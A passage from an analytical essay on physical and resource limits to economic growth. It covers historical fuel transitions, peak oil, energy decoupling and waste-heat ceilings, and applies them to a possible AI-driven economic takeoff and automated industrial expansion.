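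Warde (2025) argues in *The rise of coal* that coal replaced firewood in England because it was cheaper, not because the country ran out of trees, as an old explanation holds. The supply of firewood kept growing slowly until the middle of the eighteenth century. Between the 1580s and the 1610s, the price of coal hardly changed in London and Cambridge, while the price a Westminster college paid for a bundle of firewood rose by over 80%. A miner could produce more fuel per hour than a woodcutter, a wagonload of coal held more heat than one of wood, and a mine took up very little farmland.

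This is compatible with Wrigley's calculation. England was not running out of wood, but it could not have produced ten times as much. When the rate of supply reaches its limit, the price rises and growth slows, even though the woods are still standing.

Flooding soon limited coal mining too. At depths of 90 to 150 feet, water usually entered the mines faster than horses or waterwheels could pump it out. Early steam engines solved the problem, but they burned 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, turning less than 1% of the coal's energy into work. They made sense only at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. Engineers later made steam engines efficient enough to power factories and railways.

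All this was slow by the standards of a takeoff. Coal took about 140 years to grow from a tenth of energy use to half. Even in the first half of the nineteenth century, the fastest period in the table, total energy use grew by only 2.5% a year.

### Jevons's warning

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that coal would limit Britain's growth. Consumption was 84 million tons in 1861 and growing by about 3.5% a year. If that growth continued, Britain would burn 2.6 billion tons a year by 1961 and would use up all the coal within 4,000 feet of the surface in little more than a century. Jevons expected the rising cost of coal from deeper mines, rather than exhausted mines, to end British industry's lead over countries with cheaper coal, above all the United States.

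He was right about much of this. British coal output peaked in 1913 at 287 million tons, a little over half of what growth at 3.5% would have produced by then. The United States had already overtaken Britain. British output then fell for a century. Britain closed its last deep coal mine in 2015 and its last coal-fired power station in 2024.

But the British are several times richer than they were in 1865. Jevons's forecast was much more accurate for coal than for the economy that ran on it. He thought that nothing could replace coal, and dismissed petroleum because the known supply was small and uncertain.

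### The bet on five metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Naudé (2023), in *Melancholy Hues*, explains that Ehrlich underestimated innovation, especially in fertiliser and trade. Farmers once depended on manure and on guano shipped from Peru. Synthetic fertiliser, made from nitrogen in the air, now helps feed about half of the world's people.

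In 1980 Julian Simon, an economist who thought almost every measure of human welfare was improving, challenged Ehrlich to a bet on prices. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less. The world's population grew by about 800 million in that decade, but all five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

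Simon was also lucky. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8%. The decade they actually bet on was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich's side, partly because a cartel that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985.

However, these 99 periods overlap so heavily that they contain only about ten separate decades, and 61 wins is not clearly different from an even split. An average gain of 12.8% over ten years is only 1.2% a year. Over 25-year periods, the average gain was 15%, or less than 0.6% a year. The highest returns came from periods that ended in 2008, near the top of a commodity boom. The prices therefore show neither the steady fall that Simon's supporters infer from the bet nor a serious shortage, even though world demand for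 these metals grew enormously over the century.

More recent prices are mixed. Copper cost $13,283 a ton in early February 2026, according to Kitco's *Bullish, not breathless* (2026). That is about 50% more than in 1980 after adjusting for inflation. Tin passed $47,000 a ton in January but was still cheaper than in 1980 on the same basis. The World Bank expects both metals to set new records in 2026–27, before adjusting for inflation. A high price can mean that ore is getting scarcer or that demand has grown faster than companies can open mines. Scarcer ore would lower the ceiling on output, while a lag in opening mines would only delay growth.

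### Peak oil and energy descent

Hubbert modeled yearly oil production as a bell-shaped curve. The area under the curve is all the oil that will ever be extracted, so production peaks when half of that total has been extracted. In 1956 he assumed that the United States would extract 150 to 200 billion barrels in total and concluded that its production would peak between 1965 and 1970. Production peaked in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and had fallen to about five million by 2008.

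His forecast for the world was less accurate. It had production peaking in about 2000 at 34 million barrels a day, less than half of what the world produced that year. In *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998), the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted that production of conventional oil, the kind that flows readily from a well, would begin to decline before 2010. Conventional production did stop growing at about that time, but total oil production kept rising.

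The main reason was shale. Geologists had long known that this dense rock held oil, but the oil did not flow. American companies learned to drill sideways through the rock and crack it with water and sand at high pressure. By 2024 the United States was producing more than 13 million barrels a day, well above its 1970 peak. The forecasters' curves had been reasonable for the oil they counted, but the forecasters had left out oil that companies could not yet extract at a profit.

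Some writers still expect an "energy descent", a lasting fall in the energy available to society. They point out that companies find much less oil than they extract, and that a shale well loses most of its flow within about three years. The remaining oil also takes more energy to produce. If R is the energy obtained per unit of energy spent, the share left for other uses is

net share = 1 − 1/R

Society keeps 95% of the energy if R is 20, 90% if it is 10, and 50% if it is 2, so as R falls, the loss is hard to notice at first but later becomes severe. In 2021 Louis Delannoy and colleagues estimated that producing liquid fuels from oil takes about 15% of the energy in them, and that this share could rise to half by 2050.

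Supporters of this view doubt that other sources can fill the gap in time. Building solar farms, wind turbines and nuclear plants requires diesel, steel and other metals, and past energy transitions took half a century or more. If energy becomes too expensive, it may cause a recession, and companies then invest less in new supply.

The argument is stronger for oil than for energy as a whole. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed* points out that oil is mainly a transport fuel and is seldom used to generate electricity, which is what data centres need. Of the 632 gigawatts of generating capacity that the world added in a recent year, all but 47 were renewable. Solar panels have become cheaper as factories made more of them, while oil tends to become more expensive as companies use up the best fields. If miners and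 builders can use electricity instead of diesel, a low energy return on oil will matter less and less.

Some advocates of the energy descent view suggested in 2022 that oil production might never return to its level of late 2018, but annual production passed the 2018 total in 2023. Their most convincing point is that replacing an energy system takes a long time. A rapid fall in oil supply could hold back the whole economy for a decade or two, even if sunlight could eventually provide far more energy than oil did.

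### The societies that did not escape

Jevons and Hubbert each reasoned fairly well about a single resource. British coal and conventional American oil did peak, but people found other sources that the forecasts had left out or dismissed. This is possible only when another source exists and people can reach it. Warde attributes Britain's success mainly to the chance that a commercial economy lay on top of shallow coal.

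These cases are also a biased sample, because the best-known ones come from economies that kept growing. The Dutch used large amounts of peat and were among the richest people in Europe in the seventeenth century. Their progress had faltered by the eighteenth, according to *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, a Times Higher Education review of Wrigley's work. The Dutch economy stopped advancing, as Malthus would have expected, but it did not collapse. Wrigley attributes Britain's different outcome to coal.

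Other societies did collapse. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter studied the western Roman Empire, the Maya of the southern lowlands and the Chaco society of the American Southwest. He argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, such as by adding officials, soldiers and specialists, all of whom need food and other resources. Later additions bring smaller benefits than the first ones did. Rome's early conquests paid for themselves with treasure, but afterwards the empire had to use each year's harvest to pay for defending its long frontiers. Emperors raised taxes and put less silver in the coins. Eventually a society in this position has nothing in reserve for the next invasion or drought, and many of its people may be better off if it breaks up.

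Naudé expects modern civilisation to collapse too, and regards collapse as "a feature, and not a bug, of complexity". He suggests preparing for it, limiting the harm and perhaps building a new kind of economy afterwards.

Tainter's cases show that success is not guaranteed, but we can't infer from them how likely failure is today. Ancient societies had far fewer people working on new technology, and nearly all of their energy came from the land. Researchers also dispute the causes of many collapses. Ancient DNA that Moreno-Mayar and colleagues published in 2024 shows no sign of a population crash on Easter Island before Europeans arrived, although writers often cite the island as a case of overshoot.

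The bias is small for single commodities, because economists would still have recorded the prices if the world had run short of copper in 1950. They have also recorded failures, such as the cod fishery off Newfoundland, which Canada closed in 1992 after the stock collapsed. The bias is much more serious for industrial civilisation as a whole, because there has only been one, and we could not look back on two centuries of growth if it had failed early. So the record is fairly good evidence that people can replace a particular metal or fuel, but weak evidence that an industrial economy will always find enough energy.

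### Energy intensity and decoupling

Energy intensity is the amount of energy an economy uses per unit of output. It links the growth of the two:

1 + growth of energy use = (1 + growth of output) × (1 − fall in intensity)

If output grows by 3% and energy intensity falls by 1%, energy use grows by about 2%. Economists call this relative decoupling, because energy use grows more slowly than output. In absolute decoupling, energy use falls while output grows.

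The ecologist James Brown and colleagues compared some 220 countries in *Energetic Limits to Economic Growth* (2011). They found that energy use per person rises with income per person to the power of 0.76, so when income per person is ten times as high, energy use per person is 5.8 times as high. Mammals show a similar pattern. According to an article on Resilience, a mammal's energy use rises with its mass to the power of 3/4, so an animal ten times as heavy needs only 5.6 times as much energy. Brown's group thought the resemblance might reflect a common cause, since both animals and economies supply energy through networks. It may also be a coincidence, because the exponent for countries depends on what researchers measure. Some older studies left out firewood, which poor countries use heavily, and found that energy use rises faster than income.

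Csereklyei, Rubio Varas and Stern (2014), in *Energy and Economic Growth*, counted firewood as energy and adjusted incomes for differences in local prices. Across 99 countries they found an exponent of about 0.7, which hardly changed between 1971 and 2010. World energy intensity fell by 1.07% a year over that period, but by only 0.4% a year in the typical country, because it fell most in large economies such as the United States, China and India.

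They also found that energy intensity fell fastest in the countries that grew fastest and tended to rise slightly in countries with no growth, so it does not fall simply because time passes. The relationship between income and energy use stayed much the same for 40 years, and countries moved along it as they became richer. Britain is one of the exceptions, because its energy use per person fell slightly over the four decades even though incomes rose.

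Newer figures fit this pattern. Over the past 75 years the world economy grew 14-fold and energy demand grew six-fold, which implies an exponent of 0.68 and a fall in energy intensity of 1.1% a year. In 2025 energy use grew by 1.3% and output by a little over 3%, so intensity fell by about 2%.

The largest survey of the evidence, *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use* (Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2020), covers 835 publications selected from more than 8,000. Relative decoupling is common for materials and carbon dioxide, but long-lasting absolute decoupling is rare. Some industrial countries have cut their carbon emissions while growing, even after counting the emissions from making their imports, but material use has generally fallen only when growth was very low or negative. Since 2000, global material use has grown about as fast as global output.

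Some of the apparent progress comes from trade. If a country closes its steelworks and imports steel, its energy intensity falls, but the world's does not. A takeoff in the whole world economy could not save energy this way.

Haberl and colleagues also looked at useful exergy, the work that energy does after losses. A kilowatt-hour of electricity can do a full kilowatt-hour of work, while the same amount of heat at 80°C, in surroundings at 20°C, can do only 0.17 kilowatt-hours. Output has not decoupled from useful exergy in any lasting way. Economies have saved primary energy, such as the energy in coal or crude oil, largely by converting more of it into useful work. This saving has a physical limit, because no machine can deliver more work than the energy source contains.

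### Rebound effects and the direction of cause

Jevons had noticed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines improved. Better engines made power cheaper, so people used more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. If efficiency rises by a factor of F, energy use changes by a factor of

F^(ε − 1)

where ε measures how strongly people respond to the lower cost. If ε is 0.3, a 1% fall in the cost of driving leads people to drive about 0.3% further. Doubling the efficiency of cars then cuts fuel use by 38% rather than 50%. If ε is 1, it saves nothing, and if ε is 1.5, fuel use rises by 41%.

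Efficiency can also raise energy use by making the economy grow faster. Haberl and colleagues cite models in which better conversion of energy into useful work has been a main driver of growth, rather than a way to use less energy. We therefore can't assume that a more efficient chip or motor will reduce total energy demand. Historical figures for energy intensity already include people's responses to greater efficiency, so a forecast based on them should not add the rebound again.

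Energy use and output rise together in most countries. Energy may make growth possible, or people may buy more energy as they get richer. Many economists have tried to distinguish these explanations with Granger tests, which check whether past changes in one quantity help to predict the other. Haberl and colleagues report that the results differ by region, period and method, and that journals may prefer to publish striking ones. Csereklyei and colleagues cite an analysis that pooled this literature, and its only robust finding was that income drives energy use once energy prices are taken into account. Even a clear result would not prove the cause, because one quantity can help to predict another without causing it.

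Sudden shortages are more informative. When Arab producers cut their oil exports in 1973, the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months, and most rich economies fell into recession. There were other problems at the time, including high inflation, but few economists doubt that expensive oil contributed to the recessions. People cannot replace their cars, boilers and factories in a few months, so they have little choice but to pay more or produce less.

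Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond!*, renews the ecological economists' objection that growth theory neglects energy. In the economist David Stern's more balanced view, as summarised by Haberl and colleagues, energy strongly limits growth when it is scarce but has much less effect when it is abundant. This would explain why coal mattered so much in England, and why a modern economy can grow for years with little attention to its energy supply. In a takeoff, demand could rise so fast that energy became scarce again.

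### Energy for growth of 30% a year

Suppose output grows by 30% a year and energy use starts at 20 TW. After ten years, output is 13.8 times as large. The energy this requires depends on how fast energy use per unit of output falls. Governments agreed in 2023 to aim for a reduction of 4% a year by 2030, about twice the recent rate.

| Assumption | Yearly fall in intensity | Yearly growth in energy use | Energy use after ten years |
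|---|---|---|---|
| World average, 1971–2010 | 1.07% | 28.6% | 248 TW |
| About the 2025 rate | 2% | 27.4% | 225 TW |
| Governments' target for 2030 | 4% | 24.8% | 183 TW |
| Energy rises with output to the power of 0.7 | 7.6% | 20.2% | 125 TW |
| No growth in energy use | 23.1% | 0 | 20 TW |

Even if energy intensity fell as fast as the world has achieved or planned, energy use in a takeoff would have to grow almost as fast as output. But these rates come from an economy that was growing by 3% or 4% a year. If growth causes intensity to fall, as Csereklyei and colleagues found, intensity should fall faster in a takeoff, and the exponent of 0.7 is the better guide. The economy would then grow as much in a decade as it did in the last 75 years, and energy use would rise about six-fold, as it did over those years.

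One reason to expect this is that old machines and buildings slow improvements in efficiency, and a fast-growing economy has few of them. If the stock of equipment grows by 30% a year, more than half of it is always less than three years old.

The exponent could also be too optimistic. It comes largely from countries that could copy more efficient technology from richer ones, while a takeoff would need technology that nobody has yet. A takeoff based on factories and robots might also resemble China's industrialisation, when materials use often grew at least as fast as output. Growth mainly in software and services would probably need less energy.

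Even the 20% a year implied by the exponent is about eight times the average growth rate of world energy use since 1950. Solar power has grown faster than 20% a year for many years, but from a small base. Increasing the world's energy supply by 20% means adding 4 TW in the first year. According to the LessWrong discussion, China's factories can make about 1 TW of solar panels a year. That is the panels' output in full sunshine. Averaged over nights and cloudy days, they would supply about 0.15 TW. In many uses, electricity can replace two or three times as much energy from fuel, so a year's production of panels would cover roughly a tenth of the first year's increase.

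## Physical ceilings on energy use and waste heat

Even with unlimited clean fuel, people could not keep increasing their energy use on Earth forever, because the energy turns into heat and the planet has to warm up to get rid of it. The effect is tiny today. Energy use could grow about a hundredfold before its heat warmed the planet as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would. That would take more than two centuries at 2% growth a year, but it could take less than ten years in a takeoff.

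### Why energy use warms the planet

Energy changes form but never disappears, and nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. By the time a car stops, the energy from its fuel has warmed the exhaust, the brakes, the tyres and the air it pushed aside. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat immediately. A little energy stays locked up for longer in products such as aluminium and plastic, and a little light from street lamps escapes into space. An efficient machine needs less energy for the same job, but the energy it does use still becomes heat.

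Space has no air to carry heat away, so the Earth can lose heat only by infrared radiation. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night and the whole globe, and radiates about the same amount. If people add heat, the surface warms until the extra radiation balances it. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this balance to calculate the warming. With the Earth's values, their formula becomes

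ΔT = 288 · [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

where ΔT is the warming in degrees Celsius, 288 is the present average temperature in kelvins (15°C), and Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre.

Waste heat of 20 TW, spread over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres, comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air have a warming effect of about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. Waste heat already warms some large, dense cities noticeably, but not the planet as a whole.

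If energy use rose a hundredfold, waste heat would reach about 4 watts per square metre, similar to the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. The formula gives 1.2°C of warming, but it leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps more heat. With feedbacks, the usual best estimate for doubled carbon dioxide is about 3°C, and this much waste heat should cause roughly the same warming.

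### Sunlight, fuel and fusion

Using coal, uranium or fusion fuel adds heat to the planet because it releases energy that would otherwise stay stored. Most of the sunlight that reaches the ground turns into heat anyway, even if a solar panel first converts some of it to electricity. The panel warms the planet only if it absorbs light that the surface beneath it would have reflected. Wind and water power add almost no heat, because the Sun has already put that energy into the air and the rivers.

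Balbi and Lingam give the extra heat from solar panels as

extra heat = P · (A − a) / (1 − a)

where P is the sunlight that the panels absorb, A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3, and a is the share that the panels reflect. For perfectly black panels, the extra heat is 30% of the energy they collect.

That figure is too favorable for real panels, which turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity. If panels that reflect 10% of sunlight cover ground that reflects 30%, they absorb 20 more units out of every 100 than the ground did. They deliver about 20 units as electricity, so each unit of electricity adds one unit of heat. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would add two and a half units. Solar power therefore has a clear advantage, which is much larger where the panels cover a dark surface, such as a black roof or the sea.

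Solar power's advantage delays the heat limit by only decades if energy use grows by 2% a year or more. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, calculated when energy use would warm the Earth by 12°C. The limit is about 22,000 TW without solar power and 69,000 TW with perfectly black panels, which would have to cover over 40% of the planet. This threefold difference moves the date from 2370 to 2430 at 2% growth, and from 2120 to 2130 at 7%.

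Sunlight is also limited. About 174,000 TW reaches the top of the atmosphere, and the Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW of it. *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on the physicist Tom Murphy's blog Do the Math, estimates that covering all the world's land with solar panels at 20% efficiency would yield about 7,000 TW. That is 350 times present energy use, a level that 2% annual growth would reach in about 300 years. People could collect more sunlight in space. Beaming that energy down would add heat to the Earth, just as fusion does, but using it in space, for instance in orbital data centres, would not.

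### How hot is too hot

Calculations of the heat limit differ mainly in how much warming they allow. Mullan and Haqq-Misra chose 12°C because heat stress would then make much of the planet uninhabitable for people and other mammals, though they note that parts of the tropics might become uninhabitable after 7°C. Balbi and Lingam cite work suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6°C could destroy much of the world's biodiversity, because species depend on one another. Their upper threshold is 42°C of warming, at which water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere and the planet begins to lose its oceans to space.

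Climate models suggest that the point of no return may come sooner. In a runaway greenhouse, water vapor traps heat, which evaporates more water, until the oceans are gone. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) reports that starting this process takes 10% to 21% more sunlight, depending on the model. Using about 12,000 to 26,000 TW of non-solar energy would add the same amount of heat.

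The table shows how long energy use would take to grow from 20 TW to each threshold if none of the energy came from sunlight. Except in the row on climate models, the temperatures ignore feedbacks, so the real thresholds are probably lower.

| Threshold | Energy use (TW) | Years at 2% | Years at 15% | Years if doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect as doubled carbon dioxide | 2,000 | 233 | 33 | 7 |
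| 6°C of warming | 10,400 | 316 | 45 | 9 |
| Runaway greenhouse in climate models | 12,000–26,000 | 320–360 | 46–51 | 9–10 |
| 12°C of warming | 22,000 | 354 | 50 | 10 |
| 42°C of warming | 88,000 | 424 | 60 | 12 |
| Average temperature of 100°C | 220,000 | 470 | 67 | 13 |

People would have more than 80 years between a serious climate problem and widespread extinctions if energy use grew 2% a year, but little more than two years if it doubled every year.

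The dates depend far more on the assumed growth rate than on the physics. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner allowed only 1°C of warming, assumed that energy use would grow by 7% a year, as it had in Western economies, and concluded that the world would reach the limit in about 2050. Mullan and Haqq-Misra repeated the calculation with growth of 2% to 2.6% and a limit of 12°C, and got dates between 2290 and 2370. With von Hoerner's 7%, they would have got a date of about 2120 even for the 12°C limit.

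Astronomers often discuss such limits in terms of the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 for classifying civilisations by their energy use. A type I civilisation uses roughly the energy available to a planet, type II the output of a star and type III that of a galaxy. Later writers made the scale continuous:

K = (1/10) · log₁₀(P / 10⁶)

where P is power in watts. Humanity is at about 0.73. Type I corresponds to 10,000 TW, which is close to the 6°C threshold in the table.

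Balbi and Lingam conclude that waste heat would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable before its civilisation passed about 0.85 to 0.9 on this scale. This ceiling must be too low, because a level of 0.9 is only 1,000 TW, which by their own formula would warm the Earth by about 0.6°C. The error appears to come from entering the strength of sunlight as a multiple of its present value instead of in watts per square metre. Correcting it raises the ceiling to about 1.2, for a planet that starts out much colder than the Earth.

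Their main result does not depend on this figure. If energy use grows by 1% a year or more, a planet like the Earth becomes uninhabitable less than 1,000 years after the growth begins. They describe three possible outcomes: the civilisation keeps growing and dies out, it slows down or stops growing, or it moves much of its energy use into space. A civilisation might also reflect some sunlight away. Offsetting a hundredfold rise in energy use would require cutting the sunlight that the Earth absorbs by only 1.6%. But even blocking all of that sunlight would make room for only about 122,000 TW of other heat, and a civilisation that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in 13 years.

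### Murphy's case against endless economic growth

In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), Murphy started from energy use of 18 TW and assumed growth of 2.3% a year, which multiplies energy use by ten each century. At that rate, in about 400 years people would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They would need the Sun's entire output in 1,300 years and the output of every star in the Milky Way in 2,400, although light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Murphy uses this calculation to show that past growth rates cannot continue, not as a forecast, and expects energy use to stop growing much sooner.

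Few economists dispute this. The disagreement is over Murphy's further claim that economic growth must end soon after growth in energy use does, an argument he had begun to develop in *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011). He argues that energy intensity cannot keep falling by about 1% a year for long. Electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light.

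That leaves growth in activities that need little energy, such as counselling or the art trade. Suppose these activities make up half of the economy when energy use stops growing, and output still grows by 2.3% a year. After a century, food, energy and materials would make up only 5% of the economy, and after two centuries 0.5%. They would be almost free, though nobody can live without them. Murphy considers this absurd, because one rich person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. He concludes that physical goods must keep some minimum share of the economy. If that share were a quarter, the economy could at most double after energy use levelled off.

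The economist Noah Smith, who trained in physics, answered an earlier version of this argument in 2012 and later reposted the reply on his blog, Noahpinion. He accepts the limit on energy but points out that economists measure growth in value, so the economy could grow without using more energy if people spent more of their lives in ever better virtual worlds. He also doubts that one buyer could profit from buying up the whole energy supply. Air is essential, finite and free, he notes, yet nobody corners the market in it, because the price would rise as the buyer bought and fall when they tried to sell. This is a good answer to Murphy's story about the rich buyer, but air is free because there is far more of it than people need, and Murphy describes a world where energy is scarce.

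Murphy's conclusion also doesn't follow from a minimum share of spending. Suppose people always spend a quarter of their income on physical goods in fixed supply, and the quantity and quality of everything else improve by 2% a year. The prices of the physical goods rise with incomes, which keeps their share at a quarter, but output still grows by 1.5% a year. Growth would eventually stop, as Murphy expects, if the elasticity of substitution between the physical goods and everything else stayed below 1. The disagreement is therefore over whether people can keep finding more valuable uses for the same amount of energy. There is no known limit to the value of a medicine or a film, as there is to the efficiency of a lamp.

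Abbot and Malani estimated the growth of energy use from historical rates. Between 1965 and 2020, population grew by 1.54% a year, income per person by 1.73%, and output per unit of energy by 1.2%. Energy use therefore grew by 2.07% a year, which is the first two rates added together, minus the third. If output per unit of energy kept improving at that pace, a constant population could become 1.2% richer every year without using more energy. If its income per person instead kept growing at 1.73%, energy use would grow by only 0.53% a year, and a runaway greenhouse would be well over a thousand years away instead of about 300.

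Moderate growth can therefore continue for a long time within the heat limit, provided that the improvement continues. Murphy's point about motors and lamps is that the improvement may stop. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) considers the case where output and energy use stay linked. It counts greenhouse warming as well as waste heat and allows 7°C in total. If output grows by 2% a year, the world reaches that limit within a few centuries at best, even if fusion replaces fossil fuels.

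Abbot and Malani also built a model in which new ideas become harder to find. Small changes in how quickly this happens move the heat limit from less than 100 years away to never. Much of this range comes from their assumption that output keeps growing at its historical rate, so if technology slows down, the economy has to make up the difference with more energy. Energy accounts for about 2% of output in the model, so replacing each 0.1% of lost technical progress takes roughly 5% more energy, and growth in a real economy would slow long before energy use rose that much.

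Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a broader argument in *This Can't Go On* (2021). If the economy grew by 2% a year, in 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. The argument applies to value as well as energy, if the value people can get from an atom is limited. It rules out thousands more years of growth at the present rate, and Karnofsky infers that we live in an unusual period, which could end in stagnation, collapse or a burst of much faster growth. The argument doesn't show which of these is more likely, and it is compatible with several more centuries of growth like the last one.

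### Five limits and one growth rate

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, apply this kind of arithmetic to the growth of AI. Nachtrieb works at MIT's business school and Smith at the rocket company Blue Origin. If energy use D grows at a constant rate r, it reaches a limit L when D · e^(rt) = L. The time this takes is

t = k / r, where k = ln(L / D)

Multiplying a limit by ten adds only 2.3 to k. Nachtrieb and Smith calculated k for five limits, starting from world energy use of 633 exajoules a year, or 20 TW:

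| Limit | k | Years at 1% | Years at 3% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 9.1 | 910 | 303 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to 100°C | 10.0 | 1,000 | 333 | 67 |
| All fuel on Earth | 19.3–22.0 | 1,930 | 680 | 147 |
| The Sun's full output | 30.6 | 3,060 | 1,020 | 204 |
| Expansion at the speed of light | 43.6–35.5 | 4,360 | 1,343 | 237 |

The fuel is almost entirely deuterium, a form of hydrogen in seawater that fusion reactors could use. The deuterium in the oceans holds over 20 million times as much energy as all the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium. It would last 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use, but 147 years if use grew by 15% a year. Because fuel is a stock, the limit here applies to the total used over time, and k rises slightly with the growth rate.

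The speed of light limits growth once a civilisation uses whole stars. To keep growing at a rate r, it has to add new stars at that rate, so the radius of its territory must grow by r/3 a year. At 15% annual growth, the frontier would have to move faster than light once it was more than 20 light-years away. Expansion could continue after that, but the percentage growth rate would fall.

Nachtrieb and Smith choose 15% because data centres' power demand has grown that fast over the past five years. They then apply the rate to all the energy the world uses, including fuel for cars, heating and steelworks. This is a large extrapolation, because data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly 0.05 TW. At 15% a year, they would need about 40 years to reach the world's current energy use of about 20 TW. Starting from 0.05 TW, the surface would boil in a little over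 a century instead of 67 years.

They also overestimate the room for warming. Their k of 10.0 implies a starting temperature of about 255 kelvins, or −18°C, the temperature the Earth would have without greenhouse gases. Starting from the real average of 15°C gives a k of 9.3 and shortens the 67 years to 62.

More importantly, people would be in serious trouble long before the oceans boiled. DSHR's Blog's *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) makes this objection and calls 67 years an upper bound. That would be correct if all energy use grew by 15% a year. If only data centres grow at that rate, they would produce as much heat as doubled carbon dioxide after about 70 years, so the two corrections nearly cancel out. If data centres kept growing that fast for that long, 67 years would be a reasonable guide to when serious harm would begin, but a poor guide to when the oceans would boil.

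Nachtrieb and Smith give reasons to doubt such sustained growth. Electricity could become too expensive, hardware more efficient, and training data scarce. Their computer simulation does not include the climate. In it, solar panels cover the Earth's land and sea by about 2100, and fusion then meets rising demand until the deuterium runs out in 2200. By their own formula, the planet would have boiled long before 2200.

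### Waste heat in a takeoff

Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, applies Murphy's calculation to a takeoff. He supposes that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, raises economic growth to 35% a year. Starting from 18 TW, he finds that the oceans would boil about 26 years after the superintelligence is invented, compared with 414 years at 2.3% growth.

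The figure of 26 years comes from a calculation error. Naudé assumes that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast as output, or 31.5% a year, but divides by 35%. His assumptions give 30 years, a figure he also uses elsewhere in the paper. The 0.9 is also doubtful because it comes from a correlation, which measures how closely two quantities move together, not how much one changes with the other. With the exponent of about 0.7 that Csereklyei and colleagues found for energy use and income, the oceans would take about 45 years to boil, but waste heat would match the effect of doubled carbon dioxide after 22 years.

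A takeoff could also save energy, as Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, emphasise. They write the world's heat output as its present level, minus the waste that AI eliminates, plus the energy that AI uses. Their example is shipping, where calculating better routes for 40,000 large ships would take very little electricity and save tens of thousands of tons of fuel. They describe four paths:

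- Without AI, energy use grows with the economy until it passes the Earth's limit.
- On the "centrist" path, people spend the energy that AI saves on more AI and more output, so the total returns to about its present level.
- On the "environmentalist" path, they keep some of the savings, and the total stays below today's.
- On the "accelerationist" path, they use all the savings and push energy use almost up to the limit.

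Zhu and Zhu prefer the centrist path, because running close to the limit leaves no margin for surprises, while staying small could leave humanity unable to cope with other disasters. But they never estimate the limit. They suggest that it may be much lower than simple calculations imply and that the Earth can hardly shed more heat than it does now. The claim about shedding heat contradicts the Stefan–Boltzmann law, because a planet that is 1°C warmer radiates about 1,700 TW more, before feedbacks. Waste heat therefore gives little reason to hold total energy use at 20 TW, though there are other good reasons to burn less fossil fuel.

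The heat limit leaves room for a very large takeoff. If output doubled every year and energy use rose in proportion to output to the power of 0.7, energy use would reach a hundred times its present level after nine and a half years, when the economy would be about 700 times its present size. Waste heat would do little to slow growth before then, but afterward growth would have to slow sharply, shift to uses that need less energy, or move into space.

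## How fast automated industry could reproduce itself

People could use about a hundred times as much energy as they do now before waste heat became a limit, but they would first have to build the mines, factories and power stations to do so. The time this takes limits the speed of growth. If robots could do all the work, a shortage of workers would no longer slow construction, and growth would depend on how quickly machines can make more machines. Very fast growth of this kind is called an industrial explosion.

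### From directed workers to nanotechnology

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, watching them through cameras and advising them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double each worker's output, that better management could triple firms' output, and that people who lose office jobs could double the manual workforce. They estimate that together these changes could raise physical output roughly tenfold. This seems too high, because ten times the output would need nearly ten times the steel, electricity and freight, which better advice to workers cannot supply.

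In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build factories that make more robots. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things from very small parts.

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the number of robots would at first double about once a year. One method compares the value factories add in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. For American manufacturers in 2022 this ratio was about 48%, which suggests a doubling time of roughly two years. This estimate leaves out the cost of the labour that robots would have to replace, but automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

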